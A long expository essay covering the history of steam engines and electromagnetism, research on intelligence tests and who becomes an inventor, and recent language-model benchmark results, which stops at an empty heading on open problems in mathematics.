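Watt's first full-size engines did not run until 1776. When his backer John Roebuck asked what was holding them up, Watt answered, "It is always smith-work". Newcomen's piston had not needed to fit its cylinder closely, because a leather disc and a layer of water on top kept the air out. Watt wanted to keep the cylinder hot, so he closed the top and used steam instead of air to push the piston down. A layer of water would have evaporated and carried heat away, so the piston itself had to fit the cylinder closely.

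Smeaton's boring machine carried its cutter on the end of a long bar, which tended to follow any unevenness in the casting. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson developed a more accurate way to bore cannon, and he soon made a machine for boring cylinders, using a stiff bar that ran through the cylinder and rested on supports at both ends. Watt's partner Matthew Boulton reported that one cylinder, 50 inches across, was not off by more than the thickness of an old shilling at any point.

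The economist F. M. Scherer doubted that Wilkinson's machine was essential. He pointed out that a few of Watt's engines had cylinders from other makers, and that Watt could have kept the water seal and accepted some loss of heat. Watt also lacked money. He spent much of this period surveying canals, and Roebuck went bankrupt in 1773. Inaccurate boring therefore explains why the early engines were not as good as Watt wanted, but only part of the eleven-year delay.

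### The Cornish engines

Watt opposed high-pressure steam because he feared that exploding boilers would turn people against steam power. His patent, which Parliament had extended to 1800, allowed him to block many rival designs. After it expired, Cornish engineers began using higher-pressure steam. In the engine that Richard Trevithick built in 1812, steam entered the cylinder only during the first part of the stroke, sometimes only the first tenth. The valve then closed, and the expanding steam pushed the piston the rest of the way.

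Cornish copper and tin mines flooded easily, and their coal came by sea from Wales, so the mine owners had a strong reason to save fuel. In 1811 they began to pay for a monthly report on the county's pumping engines, which became known as *Lean's Engine Reporter* after the mine engineer who compiled it, Joel Lean. It listed details of each engine's design and its duty, the amount of work it did per bushel of coal. A counter in a locked box recorded each engine's strokes, so nobody could easily exaggerate them.

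Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* calls this "collective invention", the economist Robert Allen's term for rivals sharing improvements instead of patenting them. Cornish investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved anywhere in the district. Mines hired engineers for one job at a time, so a good result in the *Reporter* helped an engineer win more work. Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.38 per cent in the period up to 1812 to 0.89 per cent between 1813 and 1852, when its engines were improving fastest. Most Cornish mines waited for Arthur Woolf's 1804 engine patent to expire before installing the engine, and he did not patent the valve he invented in 1823.

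The table gives Nuvolari's figures up to 1825 and an approximate later figure:

| Engine | Duty (millions of foot-pounds per bushel) |
|---|---|
| Average Newcomen engine near Newcastle, 1769 | 5.6 |
| Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | 9.5 |
| Watt's early pumping engines | 18 |
| Watt's later pumping engines | 26 |
| Two new engines at Wheal Alfred, Cornwall, 1825 | 42 |
| Best Cornish engines, about 1840 | 90 |

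The Cornish figures are slightly inflated because a bushel of Welsh coal weighed 94 pounds, while a bushel of Newcastle coal weighed 84. This difference is far too small to explain the rise.

It is harder to say how much of the rise was due to sharing. The *Reporter* began a decade after Watt's patent expired and a year before Trevithick's new engine, so engineers might have made rapid progress with high-pressure steam even without sharing their results. But there is good reason to think sharing helped. The engines ran day and night, and some faults appeared only after long use. An engineer who could see dozens of results could learn about such faults before his own engine failed. He could also see which changes had worked before anyone knew why, much as the participants in Lille inherited faster wheels without understanding them better.

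The best theory of the time would have misled him. Scientists thought heat was an indestructible fluid called caloric. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used this theory to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, and he concluded the Cornish figures must be wrong. In 1839 Robert Armstrong, who defended the low-pressure engines of Lancashire, called the figures "gross exaggerations". Coal was cheap in Lancashire, so manufacturers there had less reason to check whether the figures were right.

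### What theory added

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot published a short book about an ideal engine. Part of what had prompted scientists to study steam was that high-pressure engines used less fuel than low-pressure ones. Carnot argued that an engine produces work when heat passes from something hot to something cold, and that the temperatures set a limit no design can beat. In its later form, the limit is

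maximum efficiency = (*T*₁ − *T*₀) / *T*₁

where *T*₁ is the temperature of the boiler and *T*₀ that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero (−273 °C). With a boiler at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is 60/373, or 16 per cent. If high-pressure steam raises the boiler to 140 °C, it becomes 100/413, or 24 per cent.

Carnot's argument explains much of what the Cornish engineers had discovered, but his book had almost no effect on them. He still believed in caloric. In the 1840s James Joule showed by experiment that mechanical work turns into heat, and in 1850 Rudolf Clausius reconciled this with Carnot's argument. William Rankine explained the results to engineers in a textbook in 1859.

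Theory then helped with a design that the Cornish engineers had given up, Woolf's "compound" engine, in which steam expanded first in a small cylinder and then in a larger one. At Wheal Alfred in 1825, a compound engine and a single-cylinder engine achieved the same duty, and the mines chose the single cylinder because it cost less to build and maintain. Steam cools as it expands and chills the cylinder wall, so the next charge of steam loses heat to the metal. Using two cylinders reduces this loss because each changes less in temperature. The saving is worthwhile only at pressures above about 60 pounds per square inch, higher than Cornish engines seem to have used.

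Engineers who thought of steam only as something that pushes had little reason to go further. John Elder, a close associate of Rankine, introduced compound engines in steamships in the early 1850s, after progress in Cornwall had slowed. Even then, nobody could calculate exactly how steam and metal would exchange heat, and designers settled many details by experiment.

Only the theory of heat came after the steam engine. Newcomen's engine used the atmosphere just as the earlier theory of air pressure suggested.

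### Why Britain industrialised first

Steam mattered less to the first factories than people often suppose. Kelly and colleagues cite an estimate that water supplied 70 per cent of Britain's industrial power in 1800 and coal 20 per cent. Economic historians have therefore asked why people invented and adopted new machines of all kinds.

Robert Allen argued in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that British people invented machines because wages in Britain were high compared with the prices of coal and capital, which made it profitable to replace workers with machines and fuel. Newcomen's engine wasted coal, but this mattered little at Britain's many coal mines. Allen also calculated that buying a spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning cotton, would have returned 38 per cent a year in Britain but only 2.5 per cent in France. Jane Humphries and Benjamin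 Schneider (2019) collected records of spinners' wages and found that most spinners earned much less than Allen had assumed. Allen disputed their reading of the records.

Kelly and colleagues think the supply of skilled metalworkers mattered more. They compared the share of men who worked in textiles across England's 41 counties in 1831. To estimate how many mechanics and toolmakers each county had trained by about 1800, they counted men in these trades who were at least 60 in the 1851 census. These skills, wages in the 1760s and access to markets together accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in this share. In their main estimate, the share was about 21 per cent higher in a county with 10 per cent more mechanical skill, and about 44 per cent lower in one with 10 per cent higher wages.

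Gloucestershire, for example, dominated the English woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics, and by 1851 the industry had moved to the factories of West Yorkshire. The later version of the study, *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023), also concludes that literacy, banks and nearness to coal explain little.

The data cover only 41 counties, so a factor that explains little in them may still have had an effect. The 2020 estimate for literacy is so imprecise that 10 per cent more literacy could have gone with anything from about 40 per cent less textile employment to a quarter more. Coal clearly mattered for metalworking, and Kelly and colleagues think it also helped to create the skills, because generations of smiths and founders had learnt to control coal fires.

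Industry may also have produced the mechanics, since Lancashire already had cotton mills that needed them by the late 1790s, when most of these men were apprentices. Kelly and colleagues therefore used watchmakers' apprenticeship fees from 1750 to 1780 to estimate the effect of skill, reasoning that fees would be low where many masters competed for apprentices. Counties with lower fees later had more mechanics, and the estimated effect of skill remained large. Low fees could still reflect something else about these counties, such as poverty, although the link between fees and skill held when the researchers allowed for local wages.

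The county study conflicts with Allen less than it seems to, because he compares Britain with other countries to explain why people invented machines, while the study shows where in England the factories grew. Manufacturers could have developed a machine because British labour was expensive by world standards, then installed it where British labour was cheapest. Kelly and colleagues challenge Allen more directly. They claim that English workers earned more because they produced more, so hiring them was no more expensive than hiring French workers.

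The skills also helped the machines spread, and the machines in turn created demand for skills. In a VoxEU article, Alexandra de Pleijt, Nuvolari and Jacob Weisdorf describe classifying the occupations of more than 2.6 million English men by skill. They found a larger share of skilled workers in counties with more steam engines, but no matching improvement in schooling. Mechanics learnt mainly from a master in a workshop, and much of what they learnt was tacit knowledge that a written examination would miss.

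Gaspard de Prony's 1790 French textbook on machinery explained steam engines better than any book in English, according to Kelly and colleagues, but French manufacturers could not consistently make steel good enough for the files workers needed to shape machine parts.

Even so, educated people may have mattered to French growth. In 2015 Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer estimated how many people in each city were interested in science and technology from subscriptions to Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, one edition of which sold more than 7,000 sets in France. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster once France began to industrialise, but not before. More literate cities tended to be more prosperous at any given time, but literacy did not predict growth. An 1840s survey of French firms also showed that those in modern industries were more productive where there had been more subscribers.

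Subscribers may have been a sign of something else that helped a city grow, although Squicciarini and Voigtländer allowed for many other differences between cities. The historian Robert Darnton found that the known buyers were mostly nobles, clergy, lawyers and officials, and that few were manufacturers. The edition also left out most of the plates that showed how craftsmen worked. People therefore probably did not build machines from its pages, but its readers may have been the ones who heard about British machines and paid for them.

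In both the French and English studies, average literacy is a poor guide to where industry grew. Each study points instead to a different small group, but the two groups could have depended on each other. For example, Watt needed both Cullen's chemistry and Wilkinson's cylinders.

### Maxwell's equations

Maxwell started from discoveries that depended on new equipment. Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 gave scientists their first source of steady electric current. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted noticed that a current in a wire moved a compass needle, and André-Marie Ampère worked out the forces between currents. In 1831 Michael Faraday found that a changing magnetic field produces a current. These effects are almost impossible to notice without batteries, coils and magnets, however hard people think. In this sense, laboratories are a form of niche construction, because the people who build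 them change what later scientists can observe.

Pothos and Widdows make a similar point about astronomy. Telescopes gave astronomers better observations, and printing made it easier to share accurate tables of them.

Maxwell's own addition concerned a gap in a circuit. When a current charges two metal plates that face each other without touching, no current crosses the space between them, but the electric field there changes. Maxwell proposed that a changing electric field produces magnetism just as a current does. In modern notation, the fields of a wave travelling through empty space in the direction *x* obey

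∂*E*/∂*x* = −∂*B*/∂*t*

∂*B*/∂*x* = −*με* ∂*E*/∂*t*

where *E* is the electric field, *B* the magnetic field and *t* time, and *μ* and *ε* are constants that describe how strongly currents and charges act on one another. The top line is Faraday's discovery. The bottom line is Maxwell's proposal, and without it the right-hand side would be zero. Differentiating the top line by *x* and the bottom line by *t*, then combining them, gives

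∂²*E*/∂*x*² = *με* ∂²*E*/∂*t*²

This is the equation of a wave that travels at speed 1/√(*με*). Each changing field produces the other, so the disturbance moves on by itself.

Maxwell could calculate the speed because Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had made the necessary measurement in 1856. They charged a jar and measured the charge by the electric force it exerted. They then discharged the jar through a coil and measured how far the current moved a magnet. From their result, Maxwell calculated a speed of 310,740 kilometres a second. He compared this with a figure of 314,858 for light, based on Hippolyte Fizeau's experiment with a spinning toothed wheel and a distant mirror. The two speeds differed by about 1.3 per cent, and by 1862 he had concluded that light was a wave of this kind.

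No experiment had shown that a changing electric field produces magnetism, so this step came from thought. Others had much of the same evidence and missed it. In 1857 Gustav Kirchhoff calculated that an electrical signal in a perfectly conducting wire would travel at about the speed of light, but he did not conclude that light was electrical. The Danish physicist Ludvig Lorenz reached that conclusion in 1867, by a different route from Maxwell's.

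Maxwell's reasoning therefore helps to explain why he succeeded where Kirchhoff did not, but it was not enough to produce the theory. He also needed a measured number, other people's experiments, calculus, and methods that earlier mathematicians had developed for describing fields. He arrived at his new term with the help of a model of spinning vortices in an invisible medium, which physicists later abandoned. He would have had little reason to trust it if the calculated speed had been nothing like that of light.

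### Hertz's sparks

Maxwell's theory implied that changing currents send out waves, but he did not say how to make and detect them in a laboratory. Other theories explained the known facts of electricity about as well. In 1883 George FitzGerald suggested that a rapid electrical discharge would produce waves a few metres long, but he had no way to detect them.

The inventor David Hughes had probably detected such waves already. In 1879 he noticed that a telephone earpiece connected to a loose electrical contact clicked when a spark jumped elsewhere in his house. He carried the receiver along a London street and could still hear clicks hundreds of metres away. When he showed this to members of the Royal Society in 1880, the physicist George Stokes told him that the clicks were caused by ordinary induction, the effect Faraday had discovered. Hughes was discouraged and did not publish. He lacked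 a theory from which he could have worked out what to measure next.

In 1879 Hermann von Helmholtz encouraged his student Heinrich Hertz to test part of Maxwell's theory, but Hertz calculated that the electrical oscillations he could produce were too slow. In 1886, at Karlsruhe, he was using a pair of coils from the college's collection when he noticed that a small discharge through one made sparks in the other. He realised that the discharge must be oscillating very fast.

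He then built a transmitter from a straight wire with a small gap in the middle and a large metal sphere or plate at each end. An induction coil, which turns a battery's low voltage into a high one, charged the two halves until a spark jumped the gap. While the spark lasted, charge flowed back and forth along the wire millions of times a second. The receiver was a loop of wire with a tiny gap, where Hertz watched for sparks in the dark.

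Sparks in the loop could still have come from ordinary induction, so in 1888 Hertz looked for an effect that only waves would produce. He put a large zinc sheet on the far wall of a lecture hall to reflect them. The loop should not spark where the outgoing and reflected waves cancel, and these places should be half a wavelength apart. He moved the loop along the hall and measured a wavelength of nearly ten metres. Using a smaller transmitter, he focused the waves with curved mirrors and bent them with a prism of several hundred kilograms of pitch, as one can with light.

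Hertz could not measure the frequency of his waves, so he calculated it from the size of his apparatus, and Henri Poincaré later found an error in the calculation. He also measured waves travelling more slowly along a wire than through air, which contradicted Maxwell's theory. In 1893 Édouard Sarasin and Lucien de la Rive repeated the experiment in a much larger hall in Geneva and found that the speeds were the same. Reflections in Hertz's smaller hall had probably distorted his measurements.

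Hertz also discovered by accident that the receiver sparked more easily when light from the transmitter's spark fell on it, and he traced this to ultraviolet light. Maxwell's theory could not explain this effect, which later helped to start quantum physics.

Engineers who used radio waves to communicate again went beyond what theory could explain. Early receivers used a glass tube of metal filings that conducted electricity better when a wave arrived, though nobody fully understood why. Physicists expected the waves to travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth should have limited their range. Guglielmo Marconi tried to send them across the Atlantic anyway, and in February 1902 a ship more than 3,000 kilometres away recorded signals from his station in Cornwall. Later that year Oliver Heaviside and Arthur Kennelly separately suggested that an electrically conducting layer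 high in the atmosphere bent the waves back to earth. Edward Appleton and Miles Barnett found good evidence of this layer in 1924, using a BBC transmitter.

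## Human intelligence tests and who becomes an inventor

Kirchhoff had much of the evidence that Maxwell had but missed what Maxwell saw. Differences in intelligence may explain some cases like this. Economists and psychologists have tested this by comparing large numbers of people's test scores from when they were young with the patents they later obtained. A patent is a poor measure of work like Maxwell's, but patent offices have recorded the names of millions of inventors.

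### The general factor

An intelligence test usually consists of several short tests. People might have to define words, repeat digits backwards, copy a pattern with coloured blocks or choose the missing piece of a design. Psychologists convert the results to a scale on which the average for each age is 100. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 per cent score above 130.

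In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. He proposed that each result depends on a general ability, which psychologists now call the general factor or *g*, and on something specific to the task. Suppose *g* correlates at 0.8 with vocabulary scores, 0.7 with the missing designs and 0.6 with the blocks. If nothing else connects these tests, the correlation between any two is the product of their correlations with *g*, so vocabulary and designs correlate at 0.56. Psychologists work backwards from the correlations between tests to estimate *g*. Squaring a test's correlation with *g* gives the share of the differences in its scores that *g* accounts for, here 64, 49 and 36 per cent. For real sets of tests, the average share is often between 40 and 50 per cent.

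Later psychologists divided ability more finely. Pothos and Widdows describe how Louis Thurstone listed seven primary abilities, including verbal fluency and perceptual speed, and how John Carroll and others arranged general and specific abilities in a hierarchy. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which depends on what they have learnt. Fluid ability declines with age, while crystallised ability grows.

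The correlations do not prove that *g* is a single thing in the brain. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson used dice to imitate tests that each drew on many small, independent abilities. The tests shared some of these abilities, so their scores correlated as Spearman expected, even though Thomson had included no general ability.

Intelligence test scores predict school results, job performance, health and even length of life. But psychologists calculate *g* entirely from differences between people, so an ability that everyone had to exactly the same degree would not show up in *g*, however much people relied on that ability. This hardly matters for predicting how people will do, but it is why Pothos and Widdows found little in this research about what sets human intelligence apart from that of other species.

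### Terman's gifted children

In 1921 the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began a study of gifted children in California. According to Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman*, he had introduced IQ testing in America almost single-handedly. He asked teachers to name their brightest pupils and the youngest child in each class, then tested these children and generally accepted those with an IQ of at least 140. He enrolled 1,528 children.

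As a group they did very well. By 1950, when their average age was about 40, the roughly 800 men had published more than 1,400 scientific, technical and professional articles and obtained more than 150 patents. Terman estimated that most such totals were 10 to 30 times what 800 randomly chosen men would be expected to produce. Fewer of the women had careers, since employers and families expected the same of them as of other women, whatever their scores. According to Nautilus, even some women with IQs above 180 had no career.

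Critics of the study often point to William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom Terman tested and rejected as boys. Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on the transistor, and Alvarez won the 1968 prize for his work on subatomic particles. None of the children Terman accepted won a Nobel Prize.

Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, simulated Terman's selection from 168,000 candidates and found that he was unlikely to have picked either of the two future laureates. Nobel Prizes are so rare, and his threshold was so high, that even a good test would probably have missed them. A simpler calculation shows why. Terman accepted about 0.9 per cent of the candidates. Even if those children were 20 times as likely as the others to win a Nobel Prize, a future laureate would have only about a 16 per cent chance of being accepted,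 because the rejected children were so much more numerous. Terman would therefore miss both laureates about 71 per cent of the time.

A child's score also varies between tests, so some children who score above 140 would score lower on a retest. In *Genius Revisited Revisited*, Gwern uses both points to explain why pupils from a selective New York elementary school became well educated and well paid, but none won a Nobel Prize.

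If Nobel Prizes are so rare that missing two laureates doesn't count against the test, then Terman's study can't show that a high IQ produces laureates either. Warne and colleagues conclude that anyone trying to predict eminence would have to measure abilities and qualities besides IQ.

Critics also point out that the successful men in the study had much the same IQs as the unsuccessful ones. But all of them had scored near or above 140, so their IQs varied too little to explain much of the difference in their success. Terman's comparison in 1940 found that the fathers of the most successful men were about three times as likely to have graduated from college as the fathers of the least successful.

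### Differences within the top 1 per cent

Very able children would all score near the maximum on a test for their own age, so researchers need a harder test to compare them. In the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley founded in 1971, 12- and 13-year-olds took the SAT, an American college entrance test designed for 17-year-olds. Their scores varied widely.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021), who took over the study from Stanley, argue that extra intelligence makes a difference even within the top 1 per cent. Some researchers had argued that it makes no difference above a certain level, but Lubinski and Benbow call this threshold an illusion. They say researchers can find differences within the top 1 per cent if they use hard enough tests and large samples, count several kinds of rare achievement, and wait long enough for people to achieve them.

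In 2008 they and Gregory Park reported on 1,586 participants who had been in the top 1 per cent and whom the study had followed for more than 25 years. Among people with the same level of highest degree, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, those with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have obtained a patent or published a scientific paper. A 2013 report covered 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000. Of these, 44 per cent had doctorates by the age of 38, compared with about 2 per cent of Americans.

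This is strong evidence that scores predict achievement even among people who are all far above average, but weaker evidence about why. By 13 these children had already had years of lessons, and high scores gave some of them access to faster courses, which may have helped them later. People with the same level of degree may also have differed in their teachers, money or encouragement.

### Inventors in Finland

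Finnish records help separate ability from family background. Finland conscripts young men, and most take an intelligence test at about age 20. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit, Ari Hyytinen and Otto Toivanen matched these scores with patents and tax records. They used the part of the test on completing visual patterns, because schooling seems to affect it least. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, even when compared with brothers close in age. Scores also mattered more for becoming an inventor than for becoming a doctor or lawyer.

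The brothers had the same parents and much the same home, so family wealth cannot fully explain why high scorers invent more. But family also mattered, and a high score made a larger difference for men whose fathers had higher incomes.

Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023), in *Parental Education and Invention*, studied 1.45 million Finns born between 1953 and 1981, of whom 9,844 had become inventors. The children of the richest parents were about ten times as likely to invent as the children of the poorest. The gap is similar in the United States, although Finland has much less inequality. It shrank greatly when the researchers controlled for parents' education. In the data, 6 per cent of people had a parent with a master's degree, compared with 19 per cent of male inventors and 24 per cent of female inventors.

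Educated parents might have passed on genes as well as advantages. To separate the effect of education from that of genes, the researchers used the distance from each parent's birthplace to the nearest university when that parent was 19. Finland opened several new universities during this period, which made it easier for people in some towns to take a degree, whatever their ability. In the main estimate, having a parent with a master's degree raised a child's chance of becoming an inventor by about 3.3 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 0.67 per cent.

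That figure is surprisingly large, because a simple comparison between people with and without such a parent gives only 1.6 points, and allowing for inherited ability should reduce the difference. The method measures the effect in families where distance from a university decided whether a parent took the degree, and education may have made more difference to them than to others. Places near a university may also differ from other places in ways that the researchers' many controls didn't capture. They found that the effect became much weaker after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the 1970s, so how much a child's family matters depends partly on the schools.

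### Inventors in New York

In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2017), Bell, Chetty and colleagues linked patents to the tax records of 1.2 million American inventors. They also followed 16.4 million people born between 1980 and 1984. About 8 in every 1,000 children of the richest 1 per cent of parents had become inventors by their early thirties, ten times the rate for children of parents with below-median incomes.

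To find out whether ability explained these gaps, the researchers used the test scores of about 430,000 children who had attended New York City's public schools, 452 of whom became inventors. Maths scores from third grade, when the children were about eight, predicted well who would become an inventor. Adding English scores to the maths scores did not improve the prediction.

In the New York sample, 1.93 per 1,000 children from the richest fifth of families became inventors, compared with 0.52 per 1,000 from the other families. The researchers calculated that if the poorer children had had the same range of maths scores as the richer ones, 0.96 per 1,000 would have become inventors. The gap would have shrunk from 1.41 to 0.97, so these scores accounted for 31 per cent of it. Eighth-grade scores accounted for 48 per cent.

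The 31 per cent figure applies only to the gap between richer and poorer children, not to invention as a whole. Scores may explain much more of the difference between two children from similar families. Among richer children, those with high maths scores were much more likely to invent than those with low scores, but high scores made much less difference among poorer children. According to a summary of the study by Opportunity Insights, a Harvard research group, low-income children in the top 5 per cent for maths were no more likely to invent than below-average children from affluent families. With only 452 inventors, the narrowest comparisons depend on few people, but the pattern is similar to the Finnish result that ability matters more in richer families.

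Bell and colleagues suspected that poorer children seldom met inventors. Across the country, 18 in every 1,000 children of inventors became inventors, compared with 2 in every 1,000 other children. To test whether genes could explain this gap, the researchers compared the technologies that parents and children patented. Patent officials sort inventions into 445 narrow classes, and a child whose parent had patented an amplifier was much more likely to patent an amplifier than an antenna. Genes seem unlikely to explain such a specific match.

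Neighbours had a similar influence. Among adults working in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those who grew up in Minneapolis, which has many medical device firms, were especially likely to patent in medical devices. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if women in their area had done so, but male inventors in the area had no effect on them. Bell and colleagues estimate that moving a child from a place like New orleans to a more inventive one like Austin would raise the child's chance of becoming an inventor by 17 to 50 per cent. They think role models and networks explain this better than good schools do, because few schools prepare children for a field as specific as amplifier design.

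The pattern is convincing evidence that children learn which field to enter from the inventors around them. It is less clear how many extra inventors this creates, because some children who follow a parent into inventing amplifiers might otherwise have invented something else. Even so, the study makes it hard to believe that American inventors are simply the most able people in their generation.

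### How scores depend on culture

Terman believed that intelligence was largely inborn, and in 1922 he endorsed a circular calling for action against "threatened racial degeneracy". Other eugenicists predicted that scores would fall because less educated people had more children, but scores rose. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn drew attention to this rise, which psychologists now call the Flynn effect. When publishers revise a test, they often give the same people both versions. Flynn found that people usually did better on the older one, which meant that the people used to set its average had performed less well than those used for the newer one. He calculated that Americans had gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978.

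The average score of Dutch conscripts on a test of visual patterns rose by about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. By the standards of 1982, the average conscript of 1952 would have scored about 80, lower than roughly nine in ten of the later men. Genes can't change that much in thirty years. Flynn doubted that the later men were so much more intelligent in everyday life, and thought modern schooling and work had made people better at classifying things and reasoning about abstract problems.

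In some countries scores have since fallen. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported in 2018 that scores rose among Norwegian conscripts born up to about 1975 and fell among those born later. They found both trends among brothers in the same families, so immigration or larger families among low scorers cannot explain the decline. Something in the men's surroundings must have changed. In the United States, Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues found that adults' scores on an online test fell between 2006 and 2018 for several kinds of reasoning but rose for mentally rotating shapes.

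Schooling accounts for part of the earlier rise. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined the results of studies covering more than 600,000 people. They grouped the studies by method:

| What researchers compared | IQ points gained per year of schooling |
|---|---|
| People with the same earlier score who had different amounts of schooling | 1.2 |
| People who did and did not have to stay at school longer after a change in policy | 2.1 |
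| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

The results in the top row could be too high if the more motivated people stayed at school longer. The other two methods largely avoid this problem, because the law or a date of birth determined who got more schooling. The largest gain comes from studies that test children soon after the extra year, so some of it may fade.

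It is also unclear whether schooling raises general ability or only particular skills. Aghion and colleagues cite a study which found that the Finnish school reform raised men's verbal scores but did not affect their ability to complete visual patterns. Dutch conscripts made their large gains on visual patterns, so schooling probably isn't the only cause of the Flynn effect.

### A people without number words

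An arithmetic test also relies on people being able to count. The Pirahã, a people of a few hundred in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Michael Frank and three colleagues (2008) showed speakers sets of objects that grew or shrank by one. As the sets grew, speakers used a particular word only for a single object. As the sets shrank from ten, they used the same word for as many as six, so it seems to mean something like "few".

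In another experiment, Pirahã adults saw up to ten spools of thread and had to lay out the same number of balloons. They made almost no mistakes when they could line up the balloons with the spools. When the experimenter hid the spools or dropped them one by one into a can, they made more mistakes as the number grew. Frank and his colleagues called number words a "cognitive technology". They concluded that people can recognise exact equality without these words, but need them to remember a quantity and compare it with another.

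In 2012 Frank and others gave English speakers tasks similar to those the Pirahã had done, while making them repeat speech aloud so that they could not count in their heads. The English speakers made the same kinds of mistakes as the Pirahã. People who know how to count evidently estimate when they cannot use number words, so the lack of these words is probably why the Pirahã did worse, rather than some other reason such as unfamiliarity with experiments.

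### Why a ranking can hide a cause

The children in the New York study needed number words to do the maths test, but all of them had learnt these words by third grade, so knowing them doesn't explain why some children became inventors and others didn't.

Suppose three traders can keep track of 5, 6 and 7 debts in their heads. After they learn to keep written accounts, they can track 500, 600 and 700. Writing explains none of the differences between the traders, before or after the change. But across all six results together, the use of writing accounts for 96 per cent of the variation.

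How much a factor explains about who becomes an inventor depends on who is in the sample. Growing up near inventors explains some of the differences between Americans because only some American children grow up near them. Alphabets, schools and electricity explain very little because nearly every American child has all three.

Comparisons between countries can reveal some of these shared causes. In 2012 the economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared international maths and science scores with economic growth in 50 countries between 1960 and 2000. Differences in starting income and years of schooling accounted for about a quarter of the variation in growth, and adding test scores raised this to about three-quarters. Countries whose pupils scored 100 points higher, on a scale where most pupils score between 400 and 600, grew about 2 percentage points faster a year. Over 40 years,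 that difference would make a country more than twice as rich as it would otherwise be.

Growth might have raised scores instead, since richer countries can afford better schools and many pupils took the tests late in the period. Hanushek and Woessmann replied that countries that spent more on schools did not generally get higher scores, and that early scores also predicted later growth. They also compared immigrants to the United States from the same countries. Immigrants from high-scoring countries tended to earn more if they had gone to school there, but not if they had come early enough to go to school in America. This suggests that schools in the high-scoring countries taught something employers valued.

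The evidence for an effect on economic growth is weaker than the evidence for an effect on earnings. Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye found in 2017 that the same scores were only weakly related to growth in the years after pupils took the tests, when their skills should have mattered most. Part of the original relationship is also due to fast-growing East Asian economies, which differed from other countries in more than their schools. Even if better scores raise growth, they may do so mainly by helping people use what others have invented, because a poor country can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods from abroad.

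## Language models in examinations, mathematics and the laboratory

In every case so far, the people who reasoned well also had bodies, teachers and tools, so it is hard to tell what reasoning could have achieved alone. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, partly separate these causes. Developers train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then train it further on tasks such as problems whose answers a computer can check. The model has no body, but it learns from more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, so studying it can tell us more about whether discovery requires a body than about whether it requires culture.

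### Scores on written and interactive tests

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. When Epoch added the hardest group, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, then solved the only problem that no model had yet solved. Epoch had corrected the test between those dates, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so errors in the test may explain some of the earlier failures.

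Unlike FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, does not state the problem to be solved. It consists of simple computer games without instructions, and the player has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all the games. The foundation reported a best score of about 0.5 per cent when it released the test in March 2026. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. It also reported that the model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that included features OpenAI had designed to manage what information stays available to it.

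The model was the same both times, much as a person is the same with and without paper. Clark and Chalmers might credit the higher score to the model and its harness together, while Adams and Aizawa might say the harness only helped the model.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, wanted a broader measure. They define artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. They list ten abilities, taken from the tradition of Cattell and Carroll, and give each 10 points:

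| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Newer models would probably score higher. The scores of zero for storing memories matter most to the question of what produced civilisation, because cumulative culture requires people to retain what they learn and improve on it.

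Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors and limbs. Turing also separated physical from intellectual abilities in 1950, whereas Pothos and Widdows regard the lack of a body as one of the chatbots' main limitations. The ten abilities don't include teaching either, so a machine could score 100 without being able to make a stone flake or show anyone how to do it. The definition also uses as its standard an adult whom other people have already educated, so we can learn little from a high score about where the ability came from.

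### Open problems in mathematics

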